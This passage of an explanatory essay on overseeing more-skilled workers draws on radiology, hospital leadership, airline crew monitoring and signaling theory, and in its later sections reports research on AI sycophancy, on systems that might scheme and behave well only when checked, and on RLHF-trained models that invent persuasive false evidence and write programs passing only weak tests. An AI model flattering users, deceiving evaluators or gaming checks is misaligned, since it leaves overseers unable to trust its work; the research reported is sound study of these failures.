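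The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent, but it is not an independent test, because Black and colleagues built the model from the same two cases. The low scores of beginner doctors with skilled technologists depend on the assumption that doctors withdraw when technologists know things they don't. In the model, doctors who stayed at the scanner despite being corrected would keep learning. The skill gap causes harm through the supervisor's reaction to it, which a supervisor can change more easily than the gap itself.

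### Learning from juniors without losing rank

Senior professionals can learn from juniors in ways that protect their position, but they do not always learn much. *Inverted Apprenticeship*, a field study of urological surgeons and investment bankers, examines how seniors learned new technologies by working with juniors. Formal training was hard for the seniors because they were busy with complex cases, were past the usual age for it and did not want to look like beginners. The study labels their four approaches seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. All four preserved or improved the seniors' standing, but the practical skill seniors gained varied widely, so continued high standing is weak evidence that a senior has mastered the new tool. Most of the approaches also left the juniors learning less.

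Staff lower in the hierarchy can also resist learning from newer colleagues. *Moving Violations* studied medical assistants and administrative staff in five primary care clinics from May 2013 to December 2014, as they moved from paper to electronic processes. Managers chose newer staff to train longer-serving ones because they considered the newer staff quick learners and less attached to the old order. The longer-serving staff did not supervise their trainers but still had status to lose, and at three clinics they resisted together. At the other two, managers rotated the job of trainer, and staff embraced the training because it offered them a way to become trainers themselves.

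Juniors may also know less than their seniors assume. In July and August 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, the management researcher Katherine Kellogg and her colleagues interviewed 78 junior consultants. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, the consultants had one or two years of experience and had just used GPT-4 on a business problem about a fictional clothing company. The researchers asked them what difficulties the technology might cause with their managers and how to deal with those difficulties.

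The juniors proposed changing what people did on each project, for instance by training users to check the model's answers. Experts would have been more likely to change the system, for instance by choosing a model that linked to its sources. To deal with inaccurate output, the juniors suggested using AI only to add to material people had written, while experts advised leaders to choose uses where errors would be acceptable. Kellogg and colleagues concluded that the juniors lacked a deep understanding of what the technology could do.

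These interviews date from an early stage of generative AI, and some of the specific advice has aged. The juniors said what they would recommend, but the interviewers did not observe them teaching a manager. The main warning applies regardless of the model. A junior who uses a tool more often than the boss may be better at using it and still be a poor judge of its errors. Supervisors who know neither the tool nor its limits can easily mistake a junior's confidence in using it for understanding.

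### Whether experts make better bosses

If supervisors struggle when they lack the skill they oversee, organisations might do better to appoint experts. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked for evidence in US News & World Report's 2009 ranking of American hospitals. She took the 100 top-ranked hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) and checked whether each chief executive had trained as a doctor. Doctors held 122 of these 300 posts but led only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals nationwide.

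Hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale than those led by other managers. In cancer care, for example, they averaged 31.6, against 23.6 for the others. Hospital size did not explain the difference, and it remained when Goodall excluded hospitals that appeared in more than one of the three lists.

The causation could easily run the other way, because the best hospitals may seek out doctors as leaders, and doctors may prefer to lead the best hospitals. Goodall accepted that the data could not rule this out, but argued that top hospitals have the widest choice of candidates, so their preference for doctors is informative in itself. However, prestigious hospitals might choose doctors for their standing in the profession rather than for any effect on care. The quality score also included a survey of doctors about each hospital's reputation.

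Later research on hospital leaders has produced mixed results. Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, cites a study of public hospitals in Chile in which better managers reduced death rates by 8%, largely because older doctors left the chief executive's post. Glenn also cites research in England that found no link between chief executives and hospital output.

Glenn's own study used a change in how Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals. The new rules rewarded better quality and penalised hospitals where many patients were readmitted soon after discharge. Glenn compared 62 non-profit hospitals that always had a clinically trained executive between 2010 and 2014 with 389 that never had one. Readmissions fell in both groups, but faster in the hospitals without a clinically trained executive. Tracking changes within hospitals gives stronger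 evidence than comparing them at a single point in time, but the comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

A faster fall in readmissions does not necessarily mean better care. Glenn cites earlier research that attributed about 40% of the general drop to hospitals selecting patients. Managers without clinical knowledge can respond strongly to a measured result, and Ouchi thought this form of control required less expertise. But these managers may be less able to tell whether care improved or the hospital only changed its mix of patients. The difference between the groups disappeared when Glenn looked only at chief executives rather than the whole executive team. This suggests that having a clinician among their senior colleagues matters for chief executives without clinical training.

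Staff seem happier under competent bosses. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, analysed surveys of workers in the United States and Britain. In a pooled American sample of about 27,000, workers rated their supervisor's competence on a four-point scale. Each step up came with about 0.3 points more job satisfaction, also on a four-point scale. Workers who gave their supervisor the highest rating were therefore nearly a full point more satisfied than those who gave the lowest, a larger difference than those linked to pay.

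About 1,600 British workers said whether their supervisor could do the worker's job and whether the supervisor knew their own job well. When Artz and colleagues considered only the first answer, each step up in the supervisor's ability to do the worker's job added about 0.13 points to the worker's satisfaction on a seven-point scale. When they considered both answers together, this fell to 0.06, while each step up in how well the supervisor knew their own job added 0.28. Supervisors who cannot do their subordinates' work may therefore still satisfy them by supervising well.

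Cheerful people might rate both their jobs and their bosses highly, which would produce the same pattern. To remove the effect of a stable personality, Artz and colleagues followed the same workers over time. The link between the two ratings remained, at about 0.2 points per step. It was 0.12 among workers who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, where mainly the supervisor's competence changed. Allowing for how friendly workers found their colleagues, a rough measure of mood, barely changed the result. But nobody had assigned the supervisors at random, and Artz and colleagues conceded that they had no perfect answer to this. Workers whose jobs improve for another reason may still give the boss some of the credit.

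Satisfied experts do not always produce more. Pilny and Roesel (2020) studied German state health ministers, who have great power over hospital capacity. When a doctor held the post, hospitals received more money and hired more doctors, whose job satisfaction tended to rise. But hospitals provided about the same amount of care, so productivity grew much more slowly. Bosses from the same profession may understand their staff's work better, but they may also favour their staff's interests.

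### Asking, withdrawing or taking over

Supervisors who cannot quickly learn the missing skill can ask the junior openly, withdraw and let the junior work, or take over the controls. Barley's study gives the best support for asking openly. At Urban, inexperienced radiologists learned from the technologists and still kept their authority. New radiologists at Suburban also asked questions, but some were about disease, which everybody expected radiologists to understand. It should be easier to begin with questions about the tool, and to say early that corrections are welcome.

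Juniors who offer corrections only as hints or asides probably do not believe that the supervisor wants to hear them, and the supervisor will miss some. A supervisor who keeps asking the same question is following the answers without learning from them, which is another early sign of trouble. Asking also fails when the junior does not know the answer either, as with the consultants and GPT-4. The supervisor then needs a second opinion from someone who knows the subject better.

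Withdrawing can be sensible if the junior is skilled and the supervisor can check the results some other way. It ends awkward exchanges and stops someone who knows less from interfering. At Suburban, though, the radiologists left because they were embarrassed, and they gave up their chance to learn how the scans were produced. A manager who sees only the finished work of an AI agent misses a similar chance. Withdrawal is going wrong when supervisors can no longer explain why the work was done in a particular way, or when they blame the operator for every fault because they cannot recognise a fault in the machine. If juniors keep coming to the office with routine questions, as they did at Urban, the supervisor has probably left before the juniors were ready.

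Taking over makes most sense when the supervisor is better at that particular task and a delay would do harm. Urban's first radiologists were more skilled than their technologists, yet the technologists learned almost nothing for 15 weeks. A less skilled supervisor who takes over also puts the weaker operator in charge of the machine. Barley describes no radiologist who took over while knowing less than the technologists, so the evidence on over-direction comes from supervisors who knew more. The first signs of over-direction at Urban were unexplained orders and orders that contradicted earlier ones. Soon the technologists were waiting for instructions even on routine steps, and the radiologists took this as proof that the technologists needed closer control.

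## How flight crews monitor, challenge and take over

Airlines settle in advance when a senior pilot should accept correction from a junior one, which the radiologists in Barley's study had to work out for themselves. An airliner's two pilots are the captain, who is legally responsible for the flight and has the final say, and the first officer, who is second in command. On each flight, one of them is the pilot flying, who handles the controls or the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and what the pilot flying does. Captains decide who takes which role, but Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, note that the two pilots usually swap after each flight. The junior pilot therefore monitors the senior one on about half of all flights.

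The captain is in charge and is usually also the more experienced and better pilot. Evidence from flight crews is still relevant to supervisors who are less skilled than those they oversee, because a first officer monitoring a captain also has to check someone better at the work, and has less authority than a supervisor to act on any doubts.

Researchers call the difference in authority between crew members the authority gradient. When it is steep, juniors may keep quiet or seniors may brush their warnings aside. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. Investigators named a steep gradient as a contributing factor, because one captain had suppressed critical concerns his crew raised. Airlines began to train crews in teamwork and speaking up. This training, called crew resource management, became mandatory for all pilots in 1995. The gradient can also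 be inverted, so that the junior is in effect in command, as happened at Detroit in 1990.

### Limits that anyone can read

Airlines make it easier to challenge a more skilled pilot by setting limits before the flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, describes in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) how this works during landing. At set heights, such as 500 feet above the ground, the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must all be within these limits. If any of them is not, the approach is "unstabilised" and the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

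The monitor only has to read an instrument, compare the number with the limit and say a standard phrase. They do not need to know how to rescue the approach, or whether the captain could still land safely. At the airline where Behrend and Dehais (2020) ran the experiment for *How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments*, the pilot flying must obey the monitor's call to "go around", whatever their ranks. The two pilots can discuss who was right once they are at a safe height.

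Supervisors in other trades can use this method if experts agree on the limit beforehand. Surgeons could decide, for example, how much blood loss requires the team to call a second surgeon, and a manager with no surgical training could then check that someone made the call. The limit has to be worth following even when it turns out to have been too cautious. Go-arounds are themselves risky, since about one in ten has a hazardous outcome, according to The Conversation.

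Crews often ignore the limits that define when the monitor should speak up. The same article cites a 2011 study in which pilots continued 95% of the unstabilised approaches they should have abandoned. Later research found that pilots felt pressure from the rest of the crew to land and were uneasy about challenging another pilot's judgement.

### What monitors miss or leave unsaid

For its 1994 review, the NTSB reexamined 37 US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had investigated in depth and concluded the crew's actions had helped cause. It found 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had listed the mistake that the other crew member failed to catch as a cause of the accident.

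Some kinds of mistake got through much more often than others:

| Type of error | Errors found | Known to have gone unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |

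The shares are rough minimums, because the records did not always show how the other pilot reacted. The shares also do not distinguish monitors who missed the mistake from those who noticed it and said nothing.

The NTSB thought that bad decisions were hard to challenge partly because many were failures to act, including 20 of the 28 that went unchallenged. If a captain forgets to turn on a piece of equipment, nobody can dispute the correction. But a captain who should abandon an approach may continue it for a minute or more, with no obvious moment for the first officer to object. The first officer may wait, hoping the captain will correct the mistake. The first officer must also be sure that the decision is wrong, and may fear that the captain will take an objection as a challenge to authority.

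The captain was the pilot flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half of all flights. To check whether captains had been flying because conditions were difficult, the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which the captain had taken over, the crew had made a causal error while taxiing, or the weather had played a part. Captains were flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot were equally likely to be flying, the chance of captains flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents would be about 1 in 270. The NTSB still declined to draw a conclusion from the pattern.

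Inexperience may also have contributed. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the position. Seven of the 16 crews whose history the NTSB could establish (44%) were on their first flight together, while figures from four airlines suggest that the normal rate is 3% to 11% of flights. A first officer who said nothing may have been deferential, new to the job, or unsure what this particular captain normally did.

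### Do captains just take the harder landings?

Becker and Ayton looked for the same pattern in a much larger set of 2,293 accidents and incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020. The set included events such as runway overruns and losses of control, but not collisions while taxiing or purely technical failures. In 841 cases, they could tell from reports who was flying, and in 597 of these (71%) it was the captain. Among the 204 events in which the aircraft was damaged beyond repair, the captain was flying in 163 (80%). The captain's share rose over the two decades, despite the training in teamwork.

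Captains take some of the harder landings because some authorities and airlines require them to fly in very poor visibility or at demanding airports such as Funchal. Captains also tend to take the controls when a flight is going badly. Of the 55 announced changes of control in the data, 52 went from the first officer to the captain.

Becker and Ayton had counted 107 events against the captain in which control had changed or both pilots had used the controls. In the first of two checks, they counted all of these against the first officer instead. That left captains flying in 490 events and first officers in 351, which reduces the captain's share to 58%, still clearly above half.

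For the second check, Becker and Ayton looked at collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should happen equally often whoever is flying. They could identify the pilot flying in 30 cases, and the first officer was flying in 16 of them and the captain in 14. This fits the assumption that the two take turns, but 30 cases are too few to establish it because, by a standard calculation, they are compatible with captains flying anywhere between about 30% and 65% of the time.

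The wildlife check also does not address the objection about harder landings, because birds hit aircraft in good weather at easy airports too. Suppose that captains fly half of all flights but 70% of the difficult ones. If most accidents happen on difficult flights, captains will be flying in nearly 70% of accidents even if they are no more likely than first officers to have one on equally difficult flights. A convincing test would compare captains and first officers on landings of equal difficulty. The NTSB came closer to this by excluding bad weather, but was left with only 15 accidents. In the newer data, the reports did not identify the pilot flying in 63% of the events. If investigators identify the pilot flying more often when it is the captain, the 71% is too high.

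Even if the pattern is real, deference is only one of three explanations that Becker and Ayton discuss. The other two are that a captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions, and that a first officer has less experience to draw on when monitoring. If the captain's workload is the main problem, it may be better for captains to monitor while first officers fly. Becker and Ayton consider this but warn that captains who never took the controls might lose their flying skill. Any supervisor who gives up hands-on work to focus on oversight runs the same risk.

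### Noticing a problem and speaking up

Behrend and Dehais separated what pilots looked at from what they decided. They put 62 airline pilots, one at a time, through an approach to Munich in a full flight simulator. Half of them flew and half monitored, and each role was split almost evenly between captains and first officers. A pilot of the opposite rank sat in the other seat and had been told by the researchers to stay neutral. The aircraft's tailwind limit for landing was 10 knots. At 700 feet, the cockpit display began to show a 17-knot tailwind, while air traffic control kept reporting one within the limit. Company procedures allowed the crew to continue, but a go-around was always an option.

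Forty-seven percent of the pilots chose to go around. Among the pilots who were monitoring, captains called for a go-around significantly more often than first officers did, but the difference between the ranks was not statistically clear among those who were flying.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the pilots looked. Below 200 feet, about 23% of monitoring pilots' glances went to the wind reading, compared with 6% for flying pilots. Captains and first officers showed no such difference, so overlooking the wind does not seem to explain why the first officers who monitored called fewer go-arounds. They may have been reluctant to overrule a captain. But captains chose to go around more often in the experiment as a whole, so the captains may just have been more cautious. The groups were small, with 16 captains and 15 first officers monitoring, and since landing was permitted, the study did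 not measure whose decision was right.

An experiment with student pilots, which one of the researchers describes in The Conversation, tested a captain's influence more directly. The students first decided alone whether to land in situations of varying risk. They then met a uniformed Air France captain, who told them an invented story about landing in bad conditions. Acting as his first officer, they made further decisions. Their likelihood of landing rose by 19% in moderately risky situations and by 15% in highly risky ones. In the moderately risky situations, it rose before they heard what the captain wanted to do, perhaps because they hoped to impress him. In the highly risky ones, it rose only after he announced his decision, and it rose more among students who found him authoritative.

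Experienced pilots also hesitate to intervene. Pilots' answers to surveys for *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (Becker, 2024) indicated that differences in status still make it harder to intervene, and that pilots in general are reluctant to take the controls from a colleague.

### The collision at Detroit

On 3 December 1990, the crew of a Northwest Airlines DC-9 got lost in fog at Detroit's main airport and taxied onto a runway where a Boeing 727 was taking off. The 727's wing struck the DC-9, which caught fire. Seven of the DC-9's passengers and a flight attendant died. The account that follows comes from the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Collision, Northwest Airlines, Inc. Flights 1482 and 299*.

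The DC-9's captain had lost his medical clearance in 1984 because of kidney stones and had regained it less than two months before the accident. He had passed his retraining, and this was his first flight without supervision. He had flown about 23,000 hours, 4,000 of them in the DC-9. The first officer had flown about 4,700 hours, but only 185 in the DC-9. He had joined the airline in May after a career in the US Air Force and was still on probation, so every captain he flew with would evaluate him.

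Shortly after they met, the captain asked the first officer whether he was experienced in operations at Detroit, and he said yes. After the accident, the first officer explained that he had meant the procedures for leaving the gate and changing radio frequencies, not the layout of the taxiways. While they waited, he also told the captain that he had ejected from aircraft twice and had retired as a lieutenant colonel. His military records supported neither claim, and he had retired as a major. He had been an experienced bomber commander and instructor, which may have made his other claims easier to believe.

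The first officer knew Detroit slightly better. He had made 22 departures and arrivals there, compared with the captain's four during retraining. But the captain believed the difference was much larger and let the first officer direct the taxiing. The NTSB called this a nearly complete and unintentional reversal of command roles.

Their route was supposed to take them along taxiway Oscar 6 and later across runway 9/27, which was not in use. Instead they continued east on another taxiway towards a junction where 9/27 met the active runway, 3 Center. The captain had several chances to discover the mistake:

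| Time | What happened | What the captain could have asked or checked |
|---|---|---|
| At the gate | The first officer said he knew Detroit | How often he had taxied to this runway, and whether ever in fog; the airport diagram, which they could have studied together |
| About 13:38 | He told the captain to turn left, adding "near as I can tell" | The compass, which would have shown them heading due east; Oscar 6 runs northwest to southeast |
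| 13:40 | He reported that they had missed Oscar 6 and were probably on Foxtrot, near a sign for Oscar 5 | The diagram, on which Oscar 5 is nowhere near Foxtrot; the captain could have stopped and asked the controller for step-by-step directions |
| 13:42 | The captain began to order a call to the controller, but the first officer broke in to say that they were facing 160 degrees and could cross | Which taxiway has that heading; the only one in the area leads straight to the junction with the active runway |
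| 13:43 | The captain asked if this was the active runway, and the first officer said it was 9/27 | The controller, whom the captain could have called himself |

The captain could learn little from the question at the gate because it was too vague. A first officer who wanted to make a good impression could say yes after 200 visits or after two, so the likelihood ratio of that answer was close to 1. He would have found it harder to mislead the captain if asked how many times he had taxied there in fog. Later, the captain did not need to know the airport better than the first officer to notice that something was wrong. He could have learned it from the compass, the diagram or the controller, without relying on the first officer's opinion.

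The captain's doubts were justified, but he kept raising them with the first officer, who had caused them. At 13:43:35, 40 seconds before the tower cleared the 727 for take-off, he stopped and told the first officer to call the controller. The first officer did not call, even when the captain repeated the order a minute later. The captain then picked up the microphone himself, but first transmitted on the wrong channel. He got through about a second before the 727's engines began to speed up, and the aircraft collided 38 seconds later. The NTSB believed that the controllers might have acted sooner if the first officer had obeyed at once.

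Besides the crew, the NTSB blamed the controllers, the airport's poor signs and markings, and the airline, which had not given either pilot proper training in crew resource management. A broken release on the rear exit contributed to the deaths.

The NTSB had seen a milder version of this in 1983, when a Korean Air Lines DC-10 collided with a small aircraft. The captain was unsure whether they were on the right runway, but the first officer, who had more recent experience of the airport, was confident, and the captain began the take-off. In both cases, the captain mistook the first officer's confidence for knowledge. A captain who defers like this or silences the first officer loses the benefit of having two pilots.

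### When agreement counts as evidence

The first officer at Detroit was willing to contradict his captain, and he was wrong. A subordinate's willingness to object is therefore poor evidence that any particular objection is correct. It is more useful for interpreting their agreement, because if a first officer would object to most mistakes, hearing no objection gives the captain some reason to think there isn't one.

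Suppose that 80% of a captain's decisions are right, and that one first officer agrees with 95% of the right decisions and 20% of the wrong ones. This officer's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 95/20, or 4.75, and raises the probability that a decision is right from 80% to 95%. If another first officer agrees with 95% of the right decisions and 90% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 1.06 and the probability rises only to 81%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a supervisor needs to know how a subordinate reacts to mistakes. The supervisor also needs to know how the subordinate reacts to correct decisions, because an objection is uninformative if it comes from someone who objects to everything.

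Supervisors can test whether subordinates will correct them by making a mistake on purpose. In a letter to the US aviation regulator, *Safety Recommendation* (1994), the NTSB suggested that the pilot flying should sometimes make deliberate mistakes in simulator training so that the monitoring pilot could practise challenging them. Supervisors in other fields can say something they know is false and see whether the subordinate corrects them. Those who know little about the work can ask an outside expert to suggest a few suitable errors.

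Researchers test language models in much the same way. They call it sycophancy when a model gives answers that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, which used medical and mathematical questions and found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. These switches matter more to a supervisor than the overall rate, because the objection made the work worse.

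A model may give in even when it can answer the question reliably. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports sycophancy rates only for multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and still got right when the options were swapped. Stating a wrong opinion still changed some of the answers, and all three models gave in more often when the user persisted over several rounds. A user who keeps objecting until the model agrees therefore learns very little from the agreement.

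More capable models are not reliably harder to mislead. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion, which reduced models' performance by an average of 7%, 11% and 34%. How well a model resisted these suggestions was only weakly related to how well it reasoned without them. Some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were highly vulnerable to misleading justifications written by another model. This is a particular risk when supervisors ask one AI system to check another's arguments.

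The most recent large comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), covered 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. The researchers counted the considerations each model offered for and against the choice a user was already leaning towards. Every model offered more for than against, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The decisions may have no single right answer, so the study does not show how often these models would endorse a factual mistake.

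Training can make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who reported that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Users may not object, since other research has found that they rate sycophantic answers more highly and have more trust in the models that give them. If developers train models on these ratings, they reward the models for agreeing with users.

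Telling a model not to be sycophantic helps somewhat. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction raised the share of correct answers from one model, Qwen, by up to 7.2 percentage points when users stated a false belief. A supervisor can also ask for the model's answer before sharing an opinion, and start a new conversation if an earlier message has revealed it. The student pilots took more risks as soon as they heard the captain's story, before he told them what he had decided.

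## Testing whether a cue can be imitated

Agreement from a language model is weak evidence because the model can agree with a wrong opinion as easily as with a right one. To test how far another cue has the same weakness, a supervisor can use a method from economics and compare the money and effort needed to show the cue without the quality behind it with the gain from showing it. This takes some knowledge of how people in a trade work, but much less than judging the work itself, so supervisors can use the test even when the skill gap is large.

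### The cost of showing a cue

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed the idea for employers, who have to set an applicant's pay before they can see how productive the applicant is. Applicants can change some of what an employer sees, such as their education, but not other things, such as their age. Spence called the cues they can change signals. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones can acquire it more easily. If it is equally hard for everyone to acquire, everyone has the same reason to do so.

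In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and education makes no difference to this. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, r, and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises any worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will not bother if r is more than 1, and the more productive ones will qualify as long as r/2 is less than 1. The employer can therefore tell them apart if

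1 < r < 2

If r is 1.5, for example, the less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, while the others would spend only 0.75. If r is 0.8, everyone qualifies, so the employer can't use education to tell the two groups apart.

Signaling may still leave the more productive workers worse off. If they make up 80% of applicants and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, which is 1.8. If they signal and r is 1.5, they earn 2 but spend 0.75 on the signal, which leaves them with 1.25. Supervisors who demand elaborate reports to expose a few poor workers may be imposing the same kind of loss on the good ones.

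Employers in Spence's model eventually learn how productive each worker is. If less productive workers began to get the same education as more productive ones, employers would notice and stop paying extra for it. Supervisors who cannot judge finished work may not notice when a cue has lost its value, and may keep trusting it.

The translation agency's glossary could quickly stop distinguishing good translators from poor ones. Suppose a good translator, who has already settled the terms, needs 15 minutes to type them up, while a poor one needs three hours to look them up. If a glossary earns a translator an extra hour's pay, only good translators will attach one. Once a language model can write a plausible glossary in a minute, both kinds of translator will attach one, and the likelihood ratio will fall towards 1.

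### How taxi drivers choose passengers

In 2001, Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust, noting that people who look for signs of trustworthiness also have to decide whether the signs are genuine. An honest person may look others in the eye, but so may a swindler who knows that people take this as a sign of honesty. A sign is reliable if showing it is worthwhile for an honest person but not for a dishonest one, given what each would gain. For example, a host who drinks from a cup gives good evidence that he hasn't poisoned it.

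In *Streetwise* (2005), Gambetta and Hamill examined whether taxi drivers in Belfast and New York reason this way. Robbers in both cities posed as passengers, as did sectarian attackers in Belfast, and drivers had to decide quickly whether to let a stranger into the car. The study did not involve a skill gap, because the drivers were judging passengers' intentions.

In Belfast, the researchers interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers, 40 ordinary customers and 10 customers whose looks put drivers off. They also interviewed 13 people who had posed as good customers to rob drivers or avoid paying. In New York, they interviewed 63 drivers and 30 customers. They also took many taxi rides and collected newspaper reports of attacks.

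According to Möllering's (2006) review of the book, drivers preferred older passengers to younger, women to men, people they knew to strangers, and people who phoned for a taxi to people who hailed one. They trusted several favourable signs together much more than any single one. An impostor would have to fake them all, which is usually harder than faking one. Drivers also needed local knowledge to interpret the signs. For example, a sober passenger was suspicious in Belfast on a Saturday night.

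A cue can be hard to fake and still be worthless. Some people in Northern Ireland believed that Catholics had closer-set eyes. The distance between a person's eyes is hard to change, but it is unrelated to their religion. Drivers also preferred white passengers to black ones, and so refused many people who would have done them no harm. Such false beliefs last because drivers who turn a passenger away never find out that they were wrong. Testing whether a cue can be imitated therefore cannot replace evidence that the cue goes with good work.

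Honest people may also display a cue to overcome such a belief. The black academic Lawrence Otis Graham waved a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get taxis to stop, but a robber could have bought the same newspaper.

Gambetta and Hamill concluded that drivers look for signs that are hard to fake. They relied mostly on what drivers told them and acknowledged that their method did not allow a proper scientific test. They did not measure whether drivers who chose passengers more carefully suffered fewer attacks. Möllering objected that drivers often described gut feelings and remained uncertain even when they combined signs. In his view, people start to trust at the point where they can no longer predict what others will do.

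*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) uses game theory to model how impostors and their targets respond to each other. In equilibrium, the rate of imitation depends on how much the targets care about catching impostors, not on how much the impostors want to succeed.

An invented example explains this result. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, always exposes bad work, and saves 200 minutes of repairs when it does. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one piece in 20 is bad. The rate of bad work settles at about that level, even if impostors stand to gain a lot, because supervisors stop checking when the rate is lower, which makes imitation safe, and check everything when it is higher, which makes imitation pointless. If repairs took 400 minutes, supervisors would have more reason to check, and the rate would settle at one in 40.

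### How a language model comes to show a cue

A poor translator saves hours by leaving out the glossary, but a language model saves almost nothing. It can produce a glossary, a list of references or a confident summary with about the same amount of computation whether the content is right or wrong. Supervisors therefore have to ask how the model came to produce the cue, which can happen in at least three ways.

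The model may have copied the cue from human writing. Experts tend to use a subject's terms correctly and qualify their claims in the right places, and a model trained on their texts learns to write like them. The style may still be some evidence of accuracy, because careful wording and true statements tend to occur together in the training text. But the model can use the same style on subjects where it has learned few of the facts.

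Raters may also have rewarded the cue, for example by preferring answers with references they hadn't looked up. Cues that raters like are then likely to appear together with errors they overlook.

Finally, a model may produce a cue because doing so helps it reach a goal, such as getting permission to continue a task. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish sycophancy from scheming. A scheming system has different aims from the people it works for and only appears to adopt theirs during training. Such a system could show a cue only when it expects someone to check. A supervisor who tested the system openly would then overestimate its reliability at other times.

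Which precautions help depends on the cause. Better raters can correct a cue that came from careless ratings, but they may not correct one that a system shows only when observed, because they see its best behaviour.

### When ratings made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training models on ratings affects people's ability to judge the models' answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for this training. The researchers first trained small models to imitate human answers, then to earn high scores. Evaluators judged answers from before and after the second stage without knowing which was which.

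In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They saw the model's answer and its argument to help them decide. Wen and colleagues tried both a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from different models.

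In the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. In a pilot study, similar evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this checking by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest of the available tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

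After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers much more often:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Highest possible likelihood ratio before | Highest possible likelihood ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
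| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. In the first case, even if evaluators had approved every correct answer, they would have approved correct answers only about 1.5 times (1/0.651) as often as wrong ones. The real ratios must have been lower, since evaluators rejected some correct answers.

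The evaluators did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and their average time on programs increased slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

Before the second stage, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After that stage, it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for its wrong answer. Imitating human arguments had taught the model to present evidence, and the rewards then made its false evidence more persuasive.

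Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, those tests favoured the worse program. The trained model's program passed all of them but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

These evaluators were experienced readers and programmers who had the skill for the task but too little time. Other people, working without time limits, had established the correct answers to the reading questions. Wen and colleagues did not test less capable evaluators. An experienced programmer who suspects a mistake can ask for another hour, but extra time is of little use to someone who could not recognise the mistake.

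Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with ordinary rewards. A supervisor cannot assume that a tool for catching planted deception will also catch misleading answers that nobody intended.

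The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, one of them Llama 2 from 2023, so its percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in the models of late 2026. Researchers still found sycophancy in leading models in 2026, which suggests that the underlying problem remains. But they did not measure how often people accept wrong answers, and a model can mislead people without agreeing with them.

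### What imitation would do to the handovers

Moore and colleagues' handover study gives a sense of how much a supervisor can lose. Supervisors gave 70% of accurate handovers the top mark for confidence, compared with only 17% of less accurate ones. Suppose that the share of accurate handovers stays at 79%, but the less accurate ones come to sound better. The same calculation as before then gives:

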